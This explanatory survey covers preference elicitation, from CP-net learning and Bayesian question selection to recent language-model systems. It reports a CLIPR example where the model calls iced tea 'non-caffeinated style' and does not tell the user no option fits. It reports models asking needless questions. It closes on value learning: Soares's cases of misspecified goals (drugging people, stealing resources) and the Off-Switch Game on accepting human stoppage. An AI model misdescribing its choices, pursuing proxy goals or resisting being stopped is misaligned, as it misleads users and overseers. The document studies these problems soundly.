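Alanazi and colleagues study how many bad answers an agent can tolerate and still learn a CP-net exactly. In their model, the user answers some questions wrongly or says "I don't know". Repeating a question doesn't help, because she always gives the same answer to it. So the agent asks about the same swap in slightly different situations.

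Suppose trips have seven yes/no attributes, each with at most one parent, and the traveller says she prefers comfort class to economy on a night flight. The agent asks about class six more times, changing a different one of the other six attributes each time. Only a change to the parent, the time of day, can reverse her real preference. Even if she makes one mistake, at least four of the six answers are "comfort", and the agent accepts the majority answer.

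This works for a tree-shaped net with n attributes, where n is more than four, if the user answers at most ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − 2 of the n − 1 checks for any swap wrongly (the brackets mean rounding down). If the user never answers wrongly but sometimes says "I don't know", up to n − 4 of the checks can go unanswered. With twenty attributes, the agent can tolerate 7 wrong answers out of 19, or 16 missing ones.

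The checks take a lot of the user's time. If the user makes no mistakes, the agent needs at most 135 questions to learn a tree-shaped net with twenty attributes. If any answer could be wrong, it has to replace each question with 19 checks, up to 2,565 in total. At ten seconds each, that is about seven hours. If answers may be missing but are never wrong, the agent needs checks only for the questions the user didn't answer.

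No method can learn the net if the user answers wrongly about every swap that one of its rows ranks. In the three-attribute net for trips, the row "by night: comfort ≻ economy" ranks only two swaps, one for direct flights and one for indirect flights. If the traveller answers both wrongly, her answers fit a different net perfectly. When an attribute depends on all the others, each of its rows ranks a single swap, so one wrong answer is enough to prevent learning the net.

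The majority vote therefore works only if the mistakes are spread out. A traveller who always picks the first option on the screen could get every check wrong, and the agent would have no sign of a problem.

In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*, Labernia, Yger and Mayag (2018) design the search for each attribute's parents to allow for contradictory answers. They tested their algorithm on synthetic and real data. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the algorithm learns an average net for several users from equivalence queries alone.

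Answers from a group can contradict each other without any of them being mistaken. If 60 travellers prefer comfort class at night and 40 prefer economy, an average net that records "comfort" describes the group fairly, but an agent that relies on it will book the wrong class for 40 of them.

### Allowing for a limited error

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, keep the worst-case approach but assume answers can be slightly wrong. The user may pick the worse option, as long as the errors stay within a set the designer fixes in advance. The agent chooses questions and a recommendation to maximize worst-case utility or minimize worst-case regret.

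The simplest version allows the same margin of error, ε, for every answer. If the traveller says she prefers B to A, the agent concludes only that 1 − w ≥ w − ε, whereas an agent that trusted her completely would conclude that 1 − w ≥ w.

| Error allowed | Possible values of w after "B" | It books | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5 | B | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | B | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.9 | C | 0.4 |

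A small margin for error protects a traveller who finds the two flights about equally good. The traveller with w = 0.9 made an error of 0.8. If the agent allowed for errors that large, it would book the same flight, with the same regret, as it would have without asking.

An alternative is to limit how many answers can be wrong and let each error be any size. Vayanos and colleagues object that this makes the agent too cautious, because it has to consider very large errors that are unlikely. But if users sometimes click on the wrong button, a limit on the number of errors may describe their mistakes better.

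Their main application is housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. They used historical data to create allocation policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and how easy they are to interpret, then asked for comparisons between them. They aim to ask about ten questions to avoid tiring people. The agent can also choose all the questions in advance, for places without a computer.

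### Giving every answer a probability

Most recent methods assume that any answer is possible but some are more likely than others. The usual model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If u is the user's utility function, the probability that she says she prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The probability that the user picks A is 50% if the two options are equally good, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The scale of u is now meaningful, because a larger scale means the user makes fewer mistakes.

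Suppose we multiply the flight scores by 5. For the traveller with w = 0.9, A is worth 4.5 and B is worth 0.5, so she says she prefers A to B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−4), or 98%. C is worth 3, so she says she prefers A to C with probability 82%.

If the agent starts by considering all values of w equally likely and the user says B by mistake, the agent still assigns a 14% probability to w being above 0.5. If it asks the same question twice more and she says A both times, this probability rises to 75%. The contradiction only makes the agent less certain. But the calculation treats the answers as independent, so it fails for users like those in the work of Alanazi and colleagues, who repeat the same mistake every time.

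The model makes two strong assumptions about preferences. The first is that the user has a complete order, because every option has a single utility. If she is torn between two flights, her answers look like those of someone who is indifferent.

Second, the model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in utility. Suppose €20 off a flight is worth 0.25 on the scale above. The model predicts that the traveller would choose the full-price ticket over an otherwise identical one with €20 off 44% of the time. People would almost never do that, because the better option is obvious. They might well make mistakes that often when choosing between two flights that differ in price, time and class, even if the difference in utility is the same. The model also leaves out any effect of the order of options on the screen or the wording of the question.

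### Choosing the most informative question

An agent can choose the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. If H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the expected information gain of a question q is

IG(q) = H(w) − Σ over answers r of P(r) × H(w after r)

We can also calculate this quantity as the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew w. A good question is therefore one that the user can answer reliably but whose answer the agent can't predict. The user can't reliably choose between two flights she finds equally good, because her answer is nearly random.

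Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, use a simpler error model, in which the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how far apart the options are. If the traveller answers one question in ten wrongly, the agent gains 0.53 bits from "A or B?" and 0.51 from "A or C?". At this error rate, an agent can gain at most 0.53 bits from a two-option question, compared with 1 bit if the user makes no mistakes, so it needs almost twice as many questions.

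They prove that under their assumptions, an agent that always picks the question with the largest immediate information gain reduces entropy as much as any plan can over a whole series of questions. The agent in the earlier example also looked only one question ahead, but it stopped too early because it valued a question only if the answer could change its decision. Information gain also rewards partial progress, but an agent that uses it may ask about things that don't affect what it will do.

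Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to predict the user's preference correctly for every pair in a given collection. They have in mind the pairs of responses that developers compare to train language models. Many existing methods ask about the pair with the most uncertain difference in utility. For each pair, Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated difference from its margin of error, then asks about the pair with the highest result.

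| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Margin minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the older methods, the agent would ask about pair 1, although it already knows which option is better. With Zhao and Jun's algorithm, it asks about pair 2.

They prove that this can save many questions. In their example, d unrelated pairs all have a clear difference except one, whose difference is a small number ε. Up to logarithmic factors, a standard method needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. For a second, more complex algorithm, they show that the main term in the number of answers is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, though the constant grows with the largest difference in utility.

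Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on a public dataset of human comparisons between responses, in batches of 50 questions and over 50 runs. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five methods they compared it with. When they used the learned models to pick the best of eight responses, two automated judges also favoured their method, though some differences were within the margin of error.

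This strategy suits an agent that needs the whole order. An agent that only has to book a good flight loses little by getting a near-tie wrong, so with this strategy it could use most of its questions on pairs that hardly matter. The proofs also assume that no pair is exactly tied and that errors follow a known model, such as the Bradley-Terry model.

### Letting a solver build the options

The flights above come from a short list, but some products have too many possible versions to list. In *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015), Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini present a method that learns weighted formulas from comparisons in such cases. They argue that users usually can't define their preferences before they see some options, so the agent has to build options to show them.

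Their formulas can include arithmetic as well as yes/no variables. One might be "flight time plus transfer time is at most five hours" and another "fewer than two stops". Each round has two steps:

- A solver searches for the options that score highest under the current weights, subject to constraints such as a budget, and the user compares two of them.
- The agent adjusts the weights to fit all the answers so far. It may leave some answers unexplained, at a penalty, so contradictions don't stop it.

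The agent doesn't know in advance which formulas matter. With 20 basic conditions, there are 9,920 ways to join up to three of them, or their negations, with "and". The second step therefore favours solutions in which most weights are zero. On problems with only yes/no attributes, the method did better than a leading Bayesian method.

Constructive elicitation also builds options, and the agent often learns weights for their numerical features. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to explanations of single steps in a Sudoku. An explanation lists the filled-in cells and the rules that together force a certain number into a cell. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation with eight cells and one rule is easier to follow than a shorter one with four cells and three rules.

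The agent gives each feature a weight and looks for the explanation with the lowest weighted total. After each answer, it raises the weight of any feature the rejected explanation had more of and lowers the weight of any feature the chosen one had more of. If cells and rules both start with a weight of 1, the explanations above have totals of 9 and 7. If the user picks the first, a step size of 0.15 lowers the weight of a cell to 0.4 and raises the weight of a rule to 1.3, so the totals become 4.5 and 5.5. A mistaken answer moves the weights the wrong way, but later answers can move them back.

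Defresne and colleagues refine this rule with the Bradley-Terry model, so that an answer the agent expected changes the weights less than a surprising one. They also prepare a large pool of options in advance so that users don't have to wait while the solver builds each new pair.

Foschini and colleagues found that the standard method, the Choice Perceptron, often showed users a second explanation that was no better than the first in any respect, so the agent learned nothing from the answer. Their method, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better on at least one feature. It also favours pairs that differ in features that have often decided the user's choices or that it has rarely tested, and rescales the features so that those with large values don't dominate.

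The first test of both methods used simulated users who gave a wrong answer 10% of the time. After 100 questions, the Sudoku explanations that the Choice Perceptron chose scored on average 200% higher than the best available under the user's own weights, where a lower score is better. MACHOP's explanations scored 40% higher on average.

Thirty people then trained both methods on Sudokus. For each of the 56 steps of a new puzzle, they compared the learned explanation with the shortest one. The table shows how often they preferred each. In the remaining cases, they had no preference.

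| Questions answered | MACHOP | Shortest | Choice Perceptron | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

After ten questions, MACHOP and the Choice Perceptron both did worse than showing the shortest explanation. MACHOP overtook that baseline by 30 questions and then levelled off, while the Choice Perceptron got worse, possibly because it overfitted. Each participant made around 400 comparisons, including those for the evaluation, in 45 to 90 minutes. The study measured which explanations people preferred, which may not be the ones that helped them understand the puzzle.

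### What was the user paying attention to?

None of these methods corrects for a user who overlooks part of what she is comparing. Suppose a traveller with w = 0.3 compares flights A and B. On the same scale as before, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose A, the flight on which she sleeps better, 12% of the time. If she thinks only about sleep while answering, the prediction rises to 82%. An agent that doesn't know she is ignoring work will conclude that she cares more about sleep than about work, and repeating the question won't correct the error.

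Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add the user's attention to the model. They multiply each feature's contribution to utility by a number β, which is zero if the user ignores that feature. For the traveller above, an agent that set β to zero for working time would learn only that she values sleep, not how she weighs it against work.

Their robot first watches the user demonstrate a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and another person. It works out which features the demonstrations covered well, which ones the user neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks questions by information gain, so it asks mostly about the neglected features. It can also tell the user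 which features to focus on, and set β to zero for the others.

In simulations, this starting point without the instructions improved the learned reward by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with a standard method that takes the demonstrations at face value. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. The instructions helped at first, but the results later got worse when the teacher had neglected only one feature, because answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the rest.

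In a user study, 12 participants each tried the old and new starting points, with and without instructions, and answered ten questions per task. The new starting point and the instructions each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more. Participants also found questions with instructions easier to answer, but didn't significantly prefer them overall. One liked balancing the features without guidance, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot named. The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study didn't test how well the method works with real users when the robot has to infer this from their demonstrations.

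## How well do language models ask about preferences and reason with them?

Merker and colleagues' robot could ask only about features its designers had listed, and nearly every method so far has the same limit. Someone lists the attributes and fixes the form of the questions in advance, and the agent often starts with no information about what people tend to like. A traveller who needs a power socket for a medical device can't tell such an agent, because it has no variable for sockets.

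A language model can ask an open question, such as "What matters to you on a long flight?", interpret the answer, and add attributes that come up in the conversation. It has also learned from text about people's choices, so before the first question it can guess that most travellers would pay to avoid a second stop.

The first systems to use these abilities include GATE (Belinda Li and colleagues, 2023) and OPEN (Kunal Handa and colleagues, 2024). In GATE, a language model asks the user open questions and keeps the transcript. According to *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), the model consults that transcript for every later decision and never writes the user's preferences down separately. OPEN adds Bayesian elicitation. Its language model proposes features and words the questions, while a Bayesian program chooses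 which two options to compare. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) objects that OPEN's language model makes up plausible features, which may not predict real choices.

### Finding attributes nobody listed

Two films can differ in thousands of ways, so one choice between them has a great many possible explanations. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to narrow these down:

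1. The model reads pairs of options and writes reasons someone might have for choosing each one.
2. It groups the reasons into themes and turns the main themes into named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films.
3. It judges which option in a pair has more of each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model converts these judgements into scores.
4. A regression links each dimension to the embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the options.

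Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, each with ten named dimensions. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Everyone made 20 choices, and about 150 people in each experiment did nothing else. For this group, a model restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

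Random directions are a weak baseline. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the options vary most, did about as well as the named dimensions on films but worse on dilemmas. The main advantage of the named dimensions for films is therefore that users can read and correct them.

### What a model can guess before the first question

An agent with a new user and no records of other people's choices usually starts from a prior that doesn't favour any attribute. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, October 2026) replaces this with a prior based on a single call to a language model.

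Utilities have no natural unit, so the model is asked for trade-offs in money. For a Swiss travel survey, it is given a short profile of the traveller and estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30, a minute matters half as much as a franc. If fares typically vary by 50 francs and journey times by 60 minutes, a typical difference in time matters 0.5 × 60 / 50 = 0.6 times as much as a typical difference in fare. The prior is then centred on −1 for cost and −0.6 for time, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The agent updates it as the traveller makes choices.

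Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets of human choices, with 100 held-out people from each. Six came from surveys with hypothetical choices, and the seventh, from London, recorded real trips. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a person's choice before the agent had seen any of that person's choices.

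| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Model told only the task | Model also told about the user | Prior fitted to other users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric cars | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
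| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The model's prior, given information about the user, beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 points. Some of the largest gains overstate the benefit of the model's prior, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets. Most of the model's contribution came from its knowledge of the task rather than from details about the user, such as age and income, which raised accuracy on three datasets but lowered it by 1 to 4 points on the other four.

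The method also did better than AutoElicit, an earlier way to get priors from language models, on three datasets and worse on one. Asking the language model to predict the choices directly was never significantly better.

The advantage is short-lived. On three datasets, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it would need between about 6 and 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it would need at most about 6, except for beer, where it would need about 65. The datasets are public, so the language model may have learned from publications about them and could do worse on a new product.

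The model also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range for each trade-off, but had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the agent learned as fast as it did with the fixed standard deviation.

### Combining conversation with Bayesian questions

In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues published GUIDE, which gets its prior from survey data and uses a language model throughout the conversation. They tested it on choosing an investment portfolio.

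Before any conversation, a developer lists dimensions such as risk tolerance and links them to measurable features of the portfolios. A program then searches a survey of investors for differences between groups. For example, if investors over 55 score 12 points below the average on planning horizon and 80% of them are below it, the program produces the rule "older investors have shorter horizons" with a confidence of 0.8. The developer can edit or delete each rule before it affects anyone.

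During the conversation, the agent keeps 200 possible sets of weights for the dimensions, each with a probability. It first looks for missing dimensions. If the user mentions something new, the language model can propose a dimension for it. The program accepts the proposal only if it matches measurable features, covers something the existing dimensions don't, and isn't self-contradictory.

Next, the agent refines the weights. It can ask the user to compare two portfolios or two dimensions, or ask about a possible rule, such as whether she would ever accept a risk level above 40%. It scores each possible question by its expected information gain about the ranking of the portfolios, and adjusts the scores to avoid relying on question types that have recently been uninformative. The language model then words the highest-scoring question. If the user replies in free text, the model converts her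 reply into evidence about each dimension.

The agent stops when its ranking has been stable for several rounds. It removes any portfolio that breaks a firm rule and recommends the remaining one with the highest expected utility. Because it measures uncertainty about the ranking rather than the weights, it doesn't ask about weights that can't change the order.

In the tests, Claude Sonnet 5 played five invented investors with hidden utility functions. Each method had 50 conversations of 15 turns with each investor and chose from 75 portfolios. The baselines included OPEN and PEBOL, a 2024 system that asks yes/no questions and updates a separate estimate of how much the user would like each option. The table shows the average regret.

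| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE with comparisons only, no survey prior or new dimensions | GUIDE with comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE's regret fell quickly and then doubled between turns 5 and 15. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions other than comparisons disturbed estimates that were already good. The version that asked only for comparisons did almost as well early on and ended with a third of the regret, so varying the question types helped little here. In normal use, the stopping rule should end the conversation before the regret rises much.

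Tiwari and colleagues attribute the good start to both the survey data and the search for new dimensions. But using the survey prior without the search gave a regret of 0.444 at turn 1, no better than the 0.442 with neither. They didn't test the search without the survey data, so the search may account for most of the improvement.

The comparison with older systems also gave GUIDE two advantages. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and the invented investors had linear utility functions, the form GUIDE assumes. Language models that talked to the investor without any of this machinery came closer to matching GUIDE. It reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors, and was only competitive with them for the other three.

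### Turning a conversation into rules

CLIPR, which Hyk and Saisubramanian published in May 2026, stores the user's preferences as a numbered list of rules in plain English and has no utility function.

The method starts with about ten example requests, each with several acceptable responses but no record of which one the user would choose. A language model looks for attributes that vary between the responses and that the conversation hasn't covered. It asks the user about those until it judges that it has enough information or runs out of questions. It then writes rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and uses them for every later decision.

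The user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy on the latest batch falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average so far, the model checks whether the rules are the cause and may ask another question. It adopts new rules only if they do at least as well as the current ones on the decisions the user has already judged. In a test where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this requirement blocked 25 of 33 proposed changes.

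Many of the rules resemble rows of a CP-net, but CLIPR doesn't record which rule matters more when it can't follow them all. In one of the paper's examples, a user who avoids caffeine after lunch asks for a drink at 3 p.m., and the options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. All three normally contain caffeine. The model picks the iced tea and calls it "non-caffeinated style" instead of telling the user that none of the options fits the rule.

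Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight baselines on household tasks, using a simulated user with a fixed profile. CIPHER, one of the baselines, infers preferences from the user's corrections. The table shows accuracy averaged over four language models and includes only the better of two versions of CIPHER.

| Tasks | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER | Solved examples only | No preference information |
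|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 50.3% |
| Putting objects away | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 38.1% | 28.0% |
| Fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 27.4% | 30.8% |

CLIPR had the highest average on all three sets. Its lead over CIPHER in putting objects away was small, though, and may not mean much because CLIPR's results there varied so much between models. CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER. Many of the rules that one model wrote also worked well with another, so a user might not have to start again when she changes assistants.

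### Ranking pairs that the data leave open

An agent can ask about a missing preference only if it notices that the preference is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B notice such gaps. The results may not hold for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.

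In one test, the models read up to 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say whether one item was preferred to another. For some pairs of items, a chain of comparisons settled the question by transitivity. For others, no chain existed in either direction, so the correct answer was that the data didn't determine the preference. The table shows accuracy with 150 comparisons, where the chains had nine steps. In the second column of each pair, the models chose from a list that included "not enough information".

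| Model | Ranked by a chain, free answer | Ranked by a chain, with list | Left open, free answer | Left open, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

All four models found every chain of three steps, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually missed the long chains and concluded that the items couldn't be ranked. This also explains part of their success on the open pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the long chains too, but when answering freely it ranked every open pair, mostly by comparing how many other items each item beat or lost to. Claude stopped doing this when given the list of answers, but it also chose "not enough information" for two thirds of the pairs that the data did rank. With the list, only Gemini did well on both kinds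 of pair.

The models made a more uniform mistake with bundles. Suppose a traveller ranks lounge access first, then a window seat, a meal and wifi. Her ranking doesn't show whether she prefers the lounge and wifi to the window seat and the meal. In such cases, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the top item, as if each item outweighed all the lower ones combined, and they seldom mentioned this assumption. They even chose one highly ranked item over as many as 20 lower ones. Letting them write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

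A booking agent that did this would never ask the traveller about the meal, because it would think it already knew her answer.

### Asking when there is no need

An agent can also ask too many questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models choose the right next step when a request is incomplete or impossible.

Suppose a traveller likes the morning flight best but hasn't said how she ranks two evening flights. The agent should book the morning flight, because it is best either way. If the agent doesn't know which of the two best flights she prefers, it should ask. If every flight is over her budget, no answer about her preferences will help, so the agent should propose the smallest change that makes a booking possible.

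The test had 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups. A solver calculated the correct answers. The tasks came in pairs, one where the model should act at once and one where it should ask a question or propose a change.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right step in 92.57% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted immediately. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, compared with less than 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for immediate action. Only half the tasks were of this kind, so the overall score may overstate how well an agent would handle ordinary requests. If nine in ten requests called for immediate action, GPT-6 Astra would choose the wrong step about 13% of the time at the same error rates.

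The original prompts didn't fully specify the required answer format, and this affected the decisions themselves. On a separate set of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues matched selected features of the two tasks so that a model couldn't tell them apart by those features. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of the pairs with the original instructions. The figure rose to 98.33% when the prompt listed the permitted decisions and what each answer had to contain.

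They also compared three sets of instructions on half of the original tasks. The most detailed set also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. The table shows how often each model got both decisions in a pair right.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.4% |
| Required answer spelled out | 89.2% | 81.7% | 91.6% |
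| Evidence requested as well | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.0% |

Designers can use this result by having the model work out the best option under each possible answer before it decides whether to ask. But adding a reminder about when to intervene made little difference once the prompt spelled out the required answer.

The test requires the model to ask whenever no option is best under every possibility, even if a wrong guess would hardly matter, which is a stricter standard than many users would apply. An agent that uses minimax regret or the expected value of information would sometimes act without asking. Each preference task also leaves out only one comparison, far fewer than a real traveller leaves out.

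### Simulated users and real ones

Hosseini et al. and Li et al. tested reasoning about preferences that were already written down, so their results don't show whether a model can elicit preferences from a person. Arcanjo et al. used real people's choices but didn't interact with those people, and GUIDE has been tested only in conversations with simulated investors. Of the three 2026 systems, only CLIPR has published tests that include conversations with people.

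Thirty participants aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on kitchen requests. For CLIPR and GATE, they first answered up to five open questions. Hyk and Saisubramanian ran the same requests with a simulated user.

| Requests and users | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, real users | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Familiar kinds, simulated user | 94.6% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
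| New kinds, real users | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| New kinds, simulated user | 97.6% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

GATE scored perfectly on familiar requests with the simulated user but 14.5 points below CLIPR with real people. This may be partly because GATE had up to 15 turns in the simulation. The simulated user also had a complete written profile and instructions never to go beyond it, while people can forget things or give vague answers. All three systems did worse with real users, so GUIDE's regret could well be higher with real investors.

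The study supports CLIPR over GATE for familiar requests, though there were only 14 of these. The two were nearly equal on new kinds of request. Participants found CLIPR less work and less frustrating, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

By showing the user a readable summary of their preferences, the agent can ask something close to an equivalence query that a person can answer. But the user's approval is weak evidence that the summary is right. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw three inferences after each choice, such as that they liked emotional films, and could keep or remove each one. Their corrections improved predictions by 4.5 percentage points on moral dilemmas. The corrections didn't improve predictions on films, yet participants clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections.

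## Why is learning what a user wants a central problem for value learning?

The less a user checks an agent's work, the more harm its mistakes about her preferences do. Research on value learning often considers the extreme case, a machine so capable that people can no longer check its plans. Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that such a machine would pursue the goal its programmers gave it, which may not be the goal they meant. If they told it to cure cancer, that goal would not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

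Adding rules doesn't solve this. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then building a machine that produces as many of them as possible. Soares points out that the machine would do best by mass-producing cheap mechanical figures that imitate happiness. If the programmers require real people, the machine might drug those people, and if drugs are forbidden, it might stimulate their brains directly. Each rule blocks one method, but the machine still maximises the same count. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

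Programs learn to recognise cats in videos from examples, although nobody can write down rules for doing it. Value learning applies the same idea to goals, which nobody can write down as rules either. As Armstrong (2015) recounts in *Motivated Value Selection*, Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that a machine could learn moral facts much as it learns facts about the world. Preference elicitation is a small version of value learning, with one user and a limited set of outcomes.

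### The attribute nobody listed

Suppose a booking agent has perfectly learned a traveller's preferences about time, stops and class, including how much each matters. She also needs a power socket, but nobody listed that as an attribute. The table uses the weights from the earlier trip example, with a made-up penalty of 20 points for a flight without a socket.

| Flight | Socket | Agent's score | Value to her |
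|---|---|---|---|
| Day, direct, economy | No | 7 | −13 |
| Day, indirect, economy | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Night, direct, comfort | Yes | 4 | 4 |

The agent books the first flight, which is worth 18 points less to her than the second. It can't detect this loss because the first flight is best under every utility function it considers possible. It therefore calculates a regret of zero and expects no benefit from asking more questions. Her answers were accurate. She does prefer direct flights when all else is equal, but these two flights also differ in other ways.

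A more thorough search makes the result worse. An agent that had found only the last two flights would have booked one with a socket. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's more general point that a system that optimises only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. If the fare were missing too, the agent would pay €5,000 more to gain one point.

The missing variable can be one that nobody has thought of. Soares describes an algorithm that had to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

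Soares concludes that a safe learner has to detect attributes it has no data about and ask about them. But it also has to identify which ones are worth asking about. His imagined system spends its first week asking about wind patterns and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. Language models make it easier to identify the relevant attributes, but the traveller's agent will still consider sockets only if the model suggests them or she mentions them.

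### Why an unsure agent asks first

An agent that knows it may have misunderstood its user has a reason to consult her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but it depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches her. It should act on her desires without adopting them. For example, if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee rather than want some itself.

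Because the human and the robot share the same reward, the human gains by teaching the robot what she wants. In the paper's example, she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.55 and she ignores how her choice affects the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.1. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 49.5. If she instead makes one of each to show that she values them about equally, her items are worth 1, which is 0.1 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 0.5 more.

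Finding the best strategies for both players reduces to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. This resembles Boutilier's model of elicitation, where the hidden state is the user's utility function.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this model to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and let the person approve or reject it. Suppose a booking agent has found a non-refundable flight. It believes the flight is worth +10 to the traveller with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the traveller knows which value is correct.

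- Book the flight: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Do nothing: 0
- Let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Letting her decide is best because she stops the booking exactly when it would harm her. If U is the value of the action and she always decides correctly, the advantage over the agent's next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

Here, that is the smaller of 6 and 8. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

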